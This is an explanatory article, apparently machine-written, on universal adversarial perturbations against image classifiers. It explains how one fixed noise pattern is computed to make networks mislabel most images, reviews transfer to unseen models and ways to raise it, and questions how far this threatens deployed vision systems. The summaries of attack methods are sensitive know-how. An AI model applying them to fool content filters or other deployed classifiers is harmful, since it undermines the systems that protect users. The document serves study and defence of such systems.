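# Universal, transferable attacks on image classifiers: how far they threaten deployed vision systems

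## The claim that one noise pattern can fool deployed vision systems

A universal adversarial perturbation is a fixed pattern of small changes to an image's pixels. The same pattern, added to unrelated photographs, can make an image classifier mislabel most of them, while a person comparing them with the originals sees little or no difference. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) first described such patterns in *Universal adversarial perturbations* and warned that attackers could use them in the real world. Other researchers have repeated the warning since. How far it holds for deployed systems is harder to establish than whether the patterns exist.

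### Classifiers, perturbations and budgets

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a list, such as "school bus" or "mixing bowl". The program receives the picture as numbers between 0 and 255, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which pass these numbers through many layers of arithmetic to compute a score for every label, then return the label with the highest score. The arithmetic contains millions of adjustable values called parameters. Engineers train the network by showing it many pictures whose labels people already know and adjusting the parameters a little at a time so that the right labels score higher. Researchers usually use ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They train a network on one part of it and test the finished network on a further 50,000 pictures.

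An adversarial perturbation can be computed with the same kind of gradients used in training, but the attacker changes the pixels instead of the parameters to lower the right label's score. The gradient shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value would reduce that score, and by how much. Changing one value has almost no effect, but a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values, and small changes across all of them add up. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (Akhtar, Mian and colleagues, 2021) dates the discovery of this weakness in deep networks to 2013.

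Without a limit the exercise would be trivial, since an attacker who may change pixels at will can paste in a different picture. Researchers therefore fix a budget, the largest change they allow to any pixel value, and write it as a number out of 255. With a budget of 10/255, a pixel value of 120 may end up anywhere between 110 and 130. In symbols, if *x* is the picture and *v* the perturbation, the classifier receives *x* + *v*, and a budget of ε requires

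|*v*ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value *i*.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2016) let *v* change each pixel value by at most 10, in pictures whose largest pixel value averages about 250. *X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) allows a change of 12/255 in its attack on CLIP, a family of public models that place images and text in one embedding space and can classify images by written labels. Some experiments instead limit the overall length of *v* (the square root of the sum of its squared values). Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues set that limit at 2,000, while a typical photograph has a length of roughly 50,000.

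A budget is a rough stand-in for "too faint to notice", and its size determines much of the outcome. Cox and Bunzel (2025) point out in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* that measures of a model's robustness can shift significantly when the budget changes, so a success rate at 10/255 is not directly comparable with one at 16/255. Some attacks have no such budget, such as a printed sticker that anyone can see but nobody finds suspicious.

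Most attacks compute a fresh perturbation for each picture. A universal perturbation is image-agnostic, meaning that it does not depend on the picture it goes onto. If *k*(*x*) is the label the classifier gives to *x*, the attacker looks for one *v* within the budget such that

P[ *k*(*x* + *v*) ≠ *k*(*x*) ] ≥ 1 − δ

for pictures *x* drawn at random from some population, where δ is the share of failures the attacker will put up with. Two things in this definition are easy to overlook. Nothing in it fixes δ, so "most images" can mean 55% or 95%. And the probability belongs to a particular population of pictures, which in nearly all of the early work meant ImageNet.

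### What the attacker needs

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do. The main division in goals is between untargeted attacks, where any wrong label will do, and targeted attacks, where the attacker wants a particular label. Knowledge and access vary more. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, reserves "white-box" for an attacker with full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. Such an attacker can compute gradients on the target model itself. Few outsiders have that much knowledge, and the taxonomy defends white-box tests mainly as a way to see how a system performs in the worst case.

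An outsider can attack in two ways. In a query attack, the attacker sends many inputs to the target and adjusts the perturbation according to the answers. This is easier when the target returns its scores, because small changes in a score show which adjustments help. When it returns only the final label, the attacker has to trace the boundary between labels by trial and error. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on their own model, called a surrogate, and uses it on the target without querying the target first. The attacker hopes that networks trained for similar tasks have similar weaknesses. Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, call query attacks more powerful and transfer attacks stealthier and cheaper. Huang and colleagues likewise argue that a long run of queries is costly and suspicious.

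Whether an attack needs the picture in advance is independent of the attacker's access to the target model. An attacker with white-box access can compute a universal perturbation on the target itself, with no transfer involved, while an attacker with only a surrogate can compute a separate perturbation for each picture. Generator attacks fall between universal and per-picture attacks. The attacker trains a network once, and it then outputs a different perturbation for each picture in a single pass. When people speak of one pattern fooling deployed systems, they mean a universal perturbation computed on a surrogate.

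| Attack | Access to the target beforehand | Needs the picture in advance? | Work for each new picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box, per image | Full | Yes | An optimisation |
| Query, per image | Answers to many inputs | Yes | Many queries |
| Transfer, per image | None | Yes | An optimisation on the surrogate |
| Generator, trained on a surrogate | None | Yes | One pass through the generator |
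| Universal, computed on a surrogate | None | No | One addition |

The bottom row shows why universal attacks cause alarm. According to *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025), they work without knowledge of the exact input, which per-image attacks require.

### The argument in five premises

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) computed universal perturbations on several ImageNet networks and then tried each pattern on the other networks. They concluded that the perturbations are "of practical relevance, as they generalize well across data points and architectures". Huang and colleagues describe their attack on CLIP as a "new, realistic safety threat". *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) goes further and calls universal perturbations "a particularly severe threat to deployed machine learning systems", because one pattern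 fools a model on many inputs without further optimisation. It also says that nobody had yet tried universal attacks on driving systems built around vision-language models (networks that take both pictures and text), so the claim of severity was an extrapolation for those systems.

Set out in full, the argument from the patterns to a practical threat has five premises:

1. One fixed pattern changes the classifier's answer on most images.
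2. The pattern also works on models that the attacker has never seen.
3. It does so on the kinds of picture that deployed systems handle, and not only on ImageNet.
4. It survives everything that stands between the attacker and the classifier.
5. The attack is cheap, and success gives the attacker something worth having.

The 2016 experiments bear on the first two premises, and even there the paper describes the patterns as doubly universal only "to some extent". For the remaining premises, it offers a video of the effect on a smartphone and the general points that adding a pattern to a picture is easy and that such small changes are hard to detect. Both points may be true, but neither shows that an attacker can get the pattern in front of a working system, or would want to.

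Each of these premises is a matter of degree, so it is hard to call the argument sound or unsound. How much success is enough depends on the attacker. Someone who can upload a forbidden picture a hundred times under a hundred accounts needs it to get through only once, so a pattern that works on 5% of attempts may be enough. If a particular picture has to pass on the first try, and the attacker is penalized for failure, the pattern must work nearly always. The fifth premise therefore sets the standard that the other four have to meet, and papers that report a success rate without specifying an attacker leave that standard undefined.

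No test can completely settle the second premise. An attacker may choose any surrogate, and Cox and Bunzel argue that a defender cannot feasibly try every attack from every possible one. They propose testing a sample of surrogates instead, including some that resemble the defender's model and some that do not. A finding that a pattern transfers to six networks, or to sixty, also rests on a sample, and its value depends on how closely those networks resemble the ones companies run.

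There is also a tension in the fifth premise. An attacker who uploads their own picture can compute a perturbation for it on a surrogate beforehand, so universality saves them only some computing time. Universality becomes essential when the attacker cannot see the picture in advance, as with frames from somebody else's camera. But then the attacker must get the pattern into the camera's view or into the data stream behind it, which may be the hardest part of the attack. Based on doubts like these, *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) concludes that the adversarial examples researchers study most are not a significant concern for real deployments.

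### Four measures of success

Papers on these attacks measure success in several ways that differ enough to change a reader's impression of the threat. The fooling rate is the share of images whose predicted label changes, whether or not the original prediction was correct. The targeted success rate is the share of perturbed images that receive the label the attacker chose. *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models* (Filus and Cruz-Duarte, 2025) reports both. Two other measures require the true labels. If *A* is the classifier's accuracy on clean images and *A*′ its accuracy under attack, the absolute accuracy drop is *A* − *A*′ and the relative accuracy drop is (*A* − *A*′)/*A*. Huang and colleagues report the relative drop as the "attack success rate".

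A hypothetical example shows how far they diverge. A classifier labels 800 of 1,000 images correctly. An attack then changes 600 of the labels. Of these, 450 were right and become wrong. Of the 150 that were already wrong, 140 change to another wrong label and 10 change to the right one by chance. The classifier now labels 350 + 10 = 360 images correctly. Suppose also that 120 of the 1,000 perturbed images receive the label the attacker wanted.

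| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fooling rate | 600 / 1,000 | 60% |
| Absolute accuracy drop | 80% − 36% | 44 percentage points |
| Relative accuracy drop | 44 / 80 | 55% |
| Targeted success rate | 120 / 1,000 | 12% |

All four figures describe one attack on one classifier. The first three matter to an attacker who only wants to confuse the classifier. The attack does poorly on the fourth, the only one that matters to an attacker who wants a weapon to pass as an umbrella.

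A reader also cannot convert one measure into another without the underlying counts. In this example, a fooling rate of 60% is compatible with any accuracy under attack from 20% (all 600 changes hit right answers) to 60% (the attack corrects all 200 wrong answers and spoils 400 right ones). The relative drop also leaves out the starting accuracy. A fall from 80% to 36% and a fall from 20% to 9% are both relative drops of 55%, but the second classifier was of little use even before the attack. The relative drop also depends on the number of classes. If an attack reduces a ten-class classifier to guessing, about one answer in ten is still right, so the relative drop cannot reach 100%.

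*Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"* (2020) describes another weakness of the fooling rate, which is that it ignores what the new label is. Misclassifying a mixing bowl as a soup bowl counts the same as misclassifying it as a school bus.

Papers also define the fooling rate differently. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues count every changed label. *SAIPAS* (2025), a study of attacks on radar image recognition, attributes to them a different formula, which divides the number of correct predictions that the attack makes wrong by the number that were correct before it. In the invented example, that gives 450/800, or 56.25%. Akhtar and colleagues define the fooling rate as the percentage of adversarial images with an incorrect prediction, which gives 64%. Under this definition, the fooling rate would be 20% even without an attack.

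### What "deployed" adds

In the laboratory, researchers usually know the target's labels, give it images of the right size and read off one answer. Mao and colleagues list how attacking a commercial service differs. The attacker doesn't know the model's architecture or its training data, and that data is larger and messier than any public dataset. The attacker can only submit images through the provider's interface and receive predictions.

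Labels are another problem, because a commercial service may have a far larger label set than ImageNet's, one the attacker cannot list, and it returns several labels at once with a confidence for each. Mao and colleagues give the example of a baseball photograph that Amazon's service labelled "sports", "sphere" and "baseball", in that order, all of them correct. The fooling rate assumes a single answer that either changes or does not, so it is unclear whether an attack that removes "baseball" but leaves "sports" should count as a success. A targeted attacker has a more basic difficulty, since the service may not have the label they want.

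A deployed system may resize, crop or compress an image before classifying it, and each of these steps changes the pixel values the attacker chose. Akhtar and colleagues distinguish digital attacks, in which the attacker controls the exact numbers the model receives, from physical attacks, in which the attacker can only alter objects or lighting in front of a camera, such as at a roadside. Most published attacks are digital. An attacker who uploads files to a website has nearly that much control, though the website may still process the files.

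Research has tended to leave out the rest of the system, which decides what to do with the classifier's answer. *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) reports interviews with 15 practitioners at European start-ups, who often described whole pipelines, sometimes with several uses of machine learning, whereas the research literature concentrates on an isolated model. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) similarly criticizes the usual threat model and suggests asking whether an attack could succeed only because of a larger failure, such as weak passwords or a lack of monitoring. Monitoring is relevant to universal perturbations because an attacker who reuses one pattern on thousands of pictures gives the defender thousands of copies to find.

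Many systems also act on an answer only when its confidence passes a threshold. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector that identifies fraudulent web pages from images and sends the cases it marks as uncertain to security analysts. In such a system, if a perturbation only lowers the classifier's confidence, the image goes to a person, who will not be misled by a pattern too faint for people to notice.

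## Image-agnostic: one perturbation for most images

The first of the five premises has the strongest experimental support. It requires a single pattern *v*, within a fixed size limit, that changes the classifier's label on at least a share 1 − δ of pictures. This is difficult because *v* must stay the same while the picture *x* varies. It is easy to find a small change that makes the classifier mislabel one picture, but there is no obvious reason why a change that works on a photograph of a teapot should also work on one of a lorry.

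### How the original algorithm builds the pattern

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues build the pattern from per-image perturbations. They start with a blank pattern, *v* = 0, and go through 10,000 ImageNet training images one at a time. If the current pattern does not already change an image's label, they compute the smallest additional perturbation *r* for which *k*(*x* + *v* + *r*) differs from *k*(*x*), and add *r* to the pattern.

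The sum may now exceed the size limit, so they project it back by replacing it with the nearest pattern within the limit. With a limit of 10, this means clipping: if a value in the pattern was 8 and the new push adds 5, the resulting 13 is reduced to 10. Clipping and later pushes can both undo part of what an earlier image contributed, so one pass through the images is usually not enough. They repeat the passes until the pattern fools at least the chosen share, 1 − δ, of the 10,000 images.

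The procedure finds a pattern within the limit, but not the smallest one that would work. Changing the order of the images produces a different pattern. The researchers made five patterns this way for the network GoogLeNet, and no two had a normalised inner product above 0.1, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. A network therefore has many universal perturbations, and learning to recognise one does not protect against the others.

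### White-box results on six networks

The researchers computed a pattern for each of six networks, with full access to the network, and tested it on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, which had played no part in making it. The fooling rates were:

| Network | Budget of 10/255 | Overall length of at most 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 87.0% |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 85.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 88.5% |
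| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 82.0% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 90.3% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 84.5% |

The rate on these unseen images was always within 2.4 percentage points of the rate on the images used to compute the pattern. This is the main evidence that the patterns are image-agnostic, since a pattern that suited only its own 10,000 images would have done much worse on new ones.

The networks rank differently in the two columns, and neither limit is always stricter. In a 224-by-224-pixel image, a pattern that changes every value by 10 has a length of about 3,880, which exceeds the limit of 2,000. But a pattern of length 2,000 may change some values by far more than 10.

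Random noise of the same size has little effect. On CaffeNet, with the length held to 2,000, the universal pattern fooled 85% of the validation images, compared with 10% for random noise. For most images, noise would need a length of around 20,000 to change the label. The researchers also tried a perturbation made for one randomly chosen image, the sum of the perturbations for all the images, and the average ImageNet picture. All did much worse than the universal pattern at comparable sizes.

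These six networks date from the mid-2010s, and all are convolutional, meaning they slide small filters across the picture. Many newer classifiers are vision transformers, which cut the picture into tiles and relate every tile to every other. According to *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer* (2026), recent studies find that universal patterns designed for convolutional networks have limitations on transformers.

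Universal noise can still greatly reduce a vision transformer's accuracy, even when it harms convolutional networks more. *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (Wang, Khosravy and colleagues, 2026) reports that the accuracy of ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, fell from 81.1% to 58.2%, a relative loss of 28%. Among convolutional networks, GoogLeNet fell from 69.8% to 40.6%, a relative loss of 42%, and ResNet-50 from 76.1% to 30.9%, a relative loss of 59%. These figures are not comparable with those in the table above, because the attack penalised large patterns instead of limiting the change to each pixel to 10/255. It also searched by mutating and recombining candidate patterns, without gradients, so a white-box attacker who used gradients might well do better against the transformer.

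### Why such patterns exist

One explanation is geometric. A classifier divides the space of possible pictures into labelled regions separated by decision boundaries. The shortest way to change a picture's label is to move it at right angles to the nearest boundary, in a direction called the normal. A linear classifier with two labels has a flat boundary with the same normal everywhere, so one large enough perturbation moves every picture on one side across it. A deep network has much more complicated boundaries. If their normals near different pictures were unrelated, the best universal perturbation would have to be about as large as random noise with the same effect.

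To see how far the directions agree, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the smallest label-changing perturbation for each of many images on CaffeNet, which points along a normal to the decision boundary. They scaled these perturbations to the same length, made them the columns of a matrix and calculated its singular values, which show how many independent directions the columns effectively span. The values dropped much faster than they do for random columns, so most of the normals lie near a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the image has pixel values.

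The researchers then drew a random vector of length 2,000 from the span of the first 100 singular vectors. It fooled the classifier on nearly 38% of a new set of images, compared with 10% for a random vector from the whole space and 85% for the algorithm's perturbation. The shared subspace explains a good part of the effect, and the rest comes from the algorithm choosing a good direction within it.

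A follow-up by the same group, *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017), explains universal perturbations mainly by the curvature of decision boundaries. A perturbation parallel to a flat boundary never crosses it, but if the boundary curves around the image, even a sideways perturbation soon does. The paper shows that very small universal perturbations must exist if the boundaries near many images curve this way along the same directions, and that deep networks have such shared directions. The review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) adds that most of a universal perturbation's energy (its squared length) lies in these directions.

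The errors are also far from random. For GoogLeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew an arrow from one label to another whenever the pattern made the network classify most images of the first class as the second. The arrows formed separate clusters, and within each cluster most arrows led to a single label. The algorithm found these dominant labels without anyone specifying them. The researchers hypothesize that dominant labels occupy large regions of the image space and are therefore easy to reach from many starting points.

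### The pattern as a feature

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) based a later explanation on what the network responds to. In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, they fed a network the image alone, the pattern alone and the two added together, and recorded all 1,000 label scores each time. They then measured whether the scores for the image or the scores for the pattern correlated better with the scores for the sum. To check this method, they first applied it to pairs of ordinary photographs laid over each other. In 445 of 1,000 pairs, the network gave the mixture the label of one of the two photographs, and in 96% of those cases that photograph's scores had the higher correlation with the mixture's.

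When a universal pattern designed to make VGG-19 answer "sea lion" was added to an image, the network's scores for the sum followed its scores for the pattern alone and had almost no correlation with its scores for the image alone. In effect, the network classified the faint pattern, and the photograph acted as background noise. An untargeted universal pattern also outweighed the image, though less clearly. With per-image perturbations, the image stayed dominant even though its label changed, and the scores for the perturbation alone had little relation to the result. This is because such a perturbation forms a misleading feature only in combination with the image it was made for.

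If images are only noise to the pattern, it should hardly matter which images an attacker uses to make it. Zhang and colleagues found that photographs from three other public collections worked only marginally less well than ImageNet's own training images. Plain white images and random noise worked less well, so something about natural photographs still helps, and the claim that images act as noise can't be taken quite literally.

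*On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (Park, Wei and colleagues, 2021) further supports this view but also limits it. The researchers cut 80-by-80-pixel patches out of targeted universal patterns and tested each patch separately. The most effective patches were those in which a person could recognise something of the target class, such as a bird's head. But the patterns contained little of what distinguishes real birds from real boats. The researchers took images from ten broad classes, gave each a random new label and added a perturbation aimed at that label. They then trained a new network on these mislabelled images and tested it on clean, correctly labelled ones. With per-image perturbations, the network reached 74.5% accuracy, so the perturbations must have carried a lot of real information about the classes. With universal patterns, it reached 23.2%, compared with 10%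 for guessing.

Patterns seem to lose information gradually as they are made to work on more images. In a related run of the experiment, patterns made to work on 16 images at once gave 34.3%, and patterns made for 256 images gave 19.1%.

The geometric and feature accounts are compatible, since the geometric account describes where the boundaries lie and the feature account describes what pushes an image across them. The experiments behind both use a few convolutional networks. Zhang, Benz and colleagues wrote in *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) that the study of why universal patterns exist was "still in its infancy". The feature account is more useful to an attacker because it implies that the attack does not require the victim's training data.

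### Variants and what each gives up

Researchers have since developed many other ways to make a universal pattern. Some simply work better. The sea-lion experiments, for example, treat the pattern like a network's parameters and adjust it by gradients averaged over batches of images, instead of one image at a time. Other methods do without something the original needed, usually at a price. The survey by Zhang and colleagues collects white-box fooling rates on the same old networks and gives 10/255 as the popular choice of budget:

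| Method | Images it uses | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original algorithm | ImageNet training images | 77.8% | 84.0% |
| Batch gradients | ImageNet training images | 95.0% | 90.1% |
| Batch gradients, targeted | Photographs from another collection | 91.6% | 79.9% |
| GD-UAP | None | 64.7% | 37.3% |
| Singular vectors | A few dozen | 60.0% | not given |

GD-UAP is a data-free method, meaning it needs the network but no images. It searches for a pattern that drives the activations in every layer as high as possible, on the theory that an overloaded network can no longer extract useful features. Its fooling rate is 13 points lower than the original algorithm's on VGG-19 and less than half as high on ResNet-152.

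The singular-vector method, by Khrulkov and Oseledets, needs very few images but succeeds somewhat less often. It calculates how strongly the output of one hidden layer responds to a small change in each pixel value. These responses form a matrix, the Jacobian, whose leading singular vector is the direction in which a small change to the image disturbs the layer most. The method uses that direction as the perturbation and needs no labels.

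Targeted patterns produce the attacker's chosen label less often than they change the label at all. In the sea-lion experiments, the patterns changed the label on 75.5% to 93.6% of images, depending on the network, but produced "sea lion" on only 49.6% to 82.9%. The attacker also has to use the same target label for all images. According to the survey, a single pattern is unlikely to be able to give different images different chosen labels.

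Class-discriminative patterns are less universal because they attack only some classes. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) argue in *CD-UAP* that a classifier that suddenly gets everything wrong will arouse suspicion, so an attacker would do better to attack a few chosen classes. Making the pattern only from images of those classes still harms the others. In a test with 100 classes, accuracy fell by 63 points on the five chosen classes and by 54 points on the other 95. The researchers therefore added a second objective that penalises changes to predictions for the remaining classes.

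With both objectives and a larger budget of 15/255, accuracy on three aircraft classes fell from 86.0% to 7.3% on ResNet-152, while accuracy on all other classes fell from 78.3% to 62.2%. The attack hurt the aircraft classes far more, but a 16-point loss on the other classes makes it hard to hide. Zhang and colleagues concede that, strictly speaking, the attack is no longer universal.

### Why generator attacks are a different thing

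Generator attacks are often listed with universal perturbations, and they come in two different designs. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations: A Survey* (Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2020) describes one of these designs, in which a network turns a random list of numbers into a pattern. Each pattern is universal because the generator never receives the picture. The generator improves on the original algorithm by supplying a range of patterns instead of one. One of these systems, NAG, has a training objective that rewards differences between its patterns, so that the generator does not settle on a single one.

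The other design takes the picture itself as input, and this is what "generator attack" means here. The difference is easiest to see in what each attack optimises:

- Universal perturbation: choose one *v* to maximise P[ *k*(*x* + *v*) ≠ *k*(*x*) ].
- Generator attack: choose parameters θ to maximise P[ *k*(*x* + *G*_θ(*x*)) ≠ *k*(*x*) ].

Both attackers do all their optimisation in advance, over a collection of pictures. When a new picture arrives, the generator attacker runs it through *G* once, with θ fixed and no further optimisation, so the attack is fast. But it isn't image-agnostic, because *G*_θ(*x*) depends on *x* and the attacker needs the picture before producing the perturbation.

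A generator that produces a perturbation for each image could ignore its input and output the same pattern every time, so universal perturbations are a special case of what it can produce. A sufficiently flexible generator should fool at least as many images within the same budget, since it can adapt to each one. Any extra success is weak evidence of what an attacker could achieve if they had to fix the pattern before the picture exists.

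A method's name doesn't always indicate whether its perturbations are universal. Zhang and colleagues note in their survey that a system called GAP can produce either image-dependent or universal perturbations, so a reader needs to check which kind a reported success rate refers to.

### What "most images" leaves out

A fooling rate is an average over many pictures, but an attacker often cares about only one. On VGG-19, the original pattern left the label unchanged on about 11,100 of the 50,000 validation images. If the system processes a picture the same way each time, the same pattern always gives the same result, so uploading a forbidden picture repeatedly with that pattern doesn't improve the attacker's chances.

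Using a hundred different patterns would help, and the original algorithm can generate them. How much it would help depends on whether pictures that resist one pattern also tend to resist the others, which average fooling rates don't show. There is some reason to think they do, because vulnerability varies widely between classes. In the class-discriminative experiments on VGG-16, a pattern made specifically against aircraft cut accuracy on them from 78.0% to 8.7%, while one made against a group of space objects cut accuracy on that group only from 56.7% to 36.7%.

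The error may also be harmless, and the fooling rate does not distinguish harmless errors from serious ones. ImageNet has separate classes for many breeds of dog, but a photo album that files them all under "dog" would not be affected by a pattern that makes the classifier mistake one terrier for another. A weapons filter would still work if it mistook a rifle for a revolver. The dominant labels suggest that many errors are larger than this, since images from many classes end up under the same few labels. Park and colleagues avoid the problem by merging 60 ImageNet classes into ten broad ones, such as dogs, birds, trucks and boats, so that a wrong answer confuses different kinds of object. An attacker who needs a particular kind of error has to use a targeted pattern and accept its lower success rate.

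Finally, a pattern has a fixed size and position. It consists of one number for each pixel value, so an attacker must stretch or crop a pattern made for pictures of 224 by 224 pixels to use it on a picture of another size. Universal patterns kept some of their effect after shifts of various sizes, but when Park and colleagues shifted targeted per-image perturbations by more than eight pixels, success fell to 10%, the rate expected from guessing.

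A universal perturbation will probably still work when shifted a few pixels, because it works on most images. Moving the pattern slightly to the right on a photograph gives nearly the same result as moving the photograph to the left, adding the pattern in its usual place, and then moving the whole thing back. The pattern will probably fool the classifier on the moved photograph, as it does on most others, and a classifier that tolerates small shifts will give the same wrong answer after the move back. This argument doesn't apply to a per-image perturbation, which was made only for the photograph in its original position. It also doesn't cover shrinking or rotating a picture after the attacker has added the pattern, because that changes the pattern too, and the definition of a universal perturbation doesn't guarantee that the altered pattern still works.

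## Network-agnostic: transfer to models the attacker has not seen

The second premise is that the pattern works on a target model whose parameters the attacker does not have. An attack that does this is network-agnostic, but only to a degree, because its success varies with both the surrogate and the target. Much of the argument still rests on 36 fooling rates that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues published with their original algorithm.

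### The 2017 transfer table

The researchers tested each of their six patterns on all six networks, with a budget of 10/255. Each row below gives one pattern's fooling rates, and the last column averages its rates on the five networks other than its own.

| Surrogate | VGG-F | CaffeNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 | Average on the other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 71.8% | 48.4% | 42.1% | 42.1% | 47.4% | 50.4% |
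| CaffeNet | 74.0% | 93.3% | 47.7% | 39.9% | 39.9% | 48.0% | 49.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 46.2% | 43.8% | 78.9% | 39.2% | 39.8% | 45.5% | 42.9% |
| VGG-16 | 63.4% | 55.8% | 56.5% | 78.3% | 73.1% | 63.4% | 62.4% |
| VGG-19 | 64.0% | 57.2% | 53.6% | 73.5% | 77.8% | 58.0% | 61.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 46.3% | 46.3% | 50.5% | 47.0% | 45.5% | 84.0% | 47.1% |

Every pattern fools a smaller share of images on other networks than on its own, and some do much worse. The VGG-19 pattern transfers well, fooling 77.8% of images on its own network and an average of 61.3% on the others, with a range of 53.6% to 73.5%. The GoogLeNet pattern falls from 78.9% to 42.9%, and the ResNet-152 pattern from 84.0% to 47.1%. The average over all 30 pairs of different networks is 52.3%, and in 17 of them the pattern fools fewer than half the images.

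The four highest transfer rates are all between networks with similar designs. VGG-16 and VGG-19 have the same design with different numbers of layers, and VGG-F and CaffeNet are similar eight-layer networks. These four rates average 73.1%, while the other 26 average 49.1%.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues write that a pattern computed on VGG-19 is likely to fool an unknown network on a new image. But they could choose VGG-19 only after testing its pattern on the other five networks. An attacker who picked one of the six surrogates blindly would have had a fooling rate of 52.3% on average.

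"Doubly universal" therefore means that one unchanged pattern altered the labels of 39% to 74% of ImageNet images on a second ImageNet network, well above what random noise achieves. It does not mean that a pattern works as well on other networks as on the one it was made for, or that it changes the labels of most images on every network an attacker might meet.

### Four ways a target can differ from the surrogate

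The table also has a condition that is easy to miss. All six networks learned from the same ImageNet photographs, choose among the same 1,000 labels and take pictures of nearly the same size. They differ mainly in architecture. A company's classifier can differ from the attacker's surrogate in at least four ways:

- Architecture, meaning the kinds of layer and how they connect.
- Training data, meaning the pictures the network learned from.
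- Label set, meaning the answers it can give.
- Training method, which includes the random starting values of the parameters, any distortion of the training pictures, and adversarial training, where engineers add attacked pictures to the training set.

Standard tests vary the architecture and keep most other things fixed. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), the commonly used transfer protocol is an untargeted attack with a budget of 16/255, and the usual single surrogate is a ResNet-50 without defensive training. The largest benchmark so far, by Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, follows that pattern. Its targets are eight ordinary networks and five defences, some of which change the training while others clean the image before classification. The targets' training methods therefore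 vary, but all the images and labels come from ImageNet.

A change in training method alone can affect a network's robustness. Wang and colleagues note that newer public versions of ResNet, trained on more strongly distorted pictures, are more robust than older versions with the same names. Results against the older versions may overstate how well an attack works on a current ResNet.

Testing with a fixed surrogate can also understate the attacker's strength. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) treats transfer as a game and compares an attacker who must use an undefended surrogate with one who may also choose a defended one. Having that choice raised the expected loss of accuracy by 12.58 percentage points on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and by 4.22 points on ImageNet. The losses became 3.73 and 2.15 times as large,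 but they started low, and the figures imply totals of only about 17 and 8 points.

### What happens when data and architecture both change

Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) had tried to test the services of large IT companies and got stuck on how an attacker could train a surrogate without knowing the victim's dataset. In *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, they varied the data source and class balance as well as the model architecture. Their framework lists eight scenarios, according to which of these three the attacker and victim share.

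| Scenario | Data source | Architecture | Class balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Same | Same | Same |
| C2 | Same | Same | Different |
| C3 | Same | Different | Same |
| C4 | Same | Different | Different |
| C5 | Different | Same | Same |
| C6 | Different | Same | Different |
| C7 | Different | Different | Same |
| C8 | Different | Different | Different |

A real attacker without white-box access does not know which row describes their situation. To get results for each row, Alecci and colleagues collected two sets of pictures, one from Bing and one from Google, for each of three two-way tasks (bikes or motorbikes, cats or dogs, men or women). They trained 72 models on these pictures, using three architectures and four class balances from 50/50 to 20/80, and ran seven optimised attacks from every model against every other model for the same task.

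Attacks transferred best when attacker and victim used the same architecture, which mattered more than any other factor. This was the case in scenarios C1, C2, C5 and C6. The researchers call the attacks "almost unsuccessful" in the other four, even though the allowed changes were large. The search for the best attack strength went up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 76/255), provided the picture kept a modest degree of similarity to the original. Crude edits, such as blurring the picture or covering part of it with a black square, did better than the optimised attacks in 79 to 101 of 336 comparisons, depending on the task. These cases clustered where the architectures differed.

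Transfer also depended on the task. Attacks transferred poorly between models that told bikes from motorbikes almost perfectly, but well between models that often confused men and women. On the harder task, telling men from women, the one attack designed for transfer nearly always succeeded in four of the eight scenarios.

A change in class balance could help or hinder the attacker. When the victim model had been trained on a 20/80 split, it was easy to get pictures from the rare class misclassified as the common one, whatever the surrogate's class balance, but very hard to do the reverse. This asymmetry helps an attacker get forbidden content past a filter that was trained on few examples of it.

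The evidence on data source is more limited. Alecci and colleagues compare attacks from Bing-trained models on Google-trained ones with attacks in the opposite direction. This shows that direction matters, but not how much a mismatch reduces attack success. They also find a statistically significant difference for cats and dogs, the task where they describe the two distributions as almost overlapping.

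All of these attacks compute a new perturbation for each picture, and the researchers warn that conclusions from two-class tasks may not extend to tasks with many classes. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) later applied the same scenarios to five deepfake detectors, using two datasets. Adversarial training helped only to a limited extent when the attacker's and defender's data differed, and in some badly mismatched cases it may have made the detector more vulnerable.

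### How attackers raise transfer

A perturbation transfers badly when it exploits quirks of one network. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, a plain iterative attack, which repeatedly nudges the pixels along the surrogate's gradient, made ResNet-50 misclassify 99.6% of images. The same perturbed images fooled the convolutional network Inception-v3 17.7% of the time and the vision transformer ViT 7.5%. Most remedies make the perturbation succeed under more varied conditions, in the hope that it will then rely on weaknesses common to many networks.

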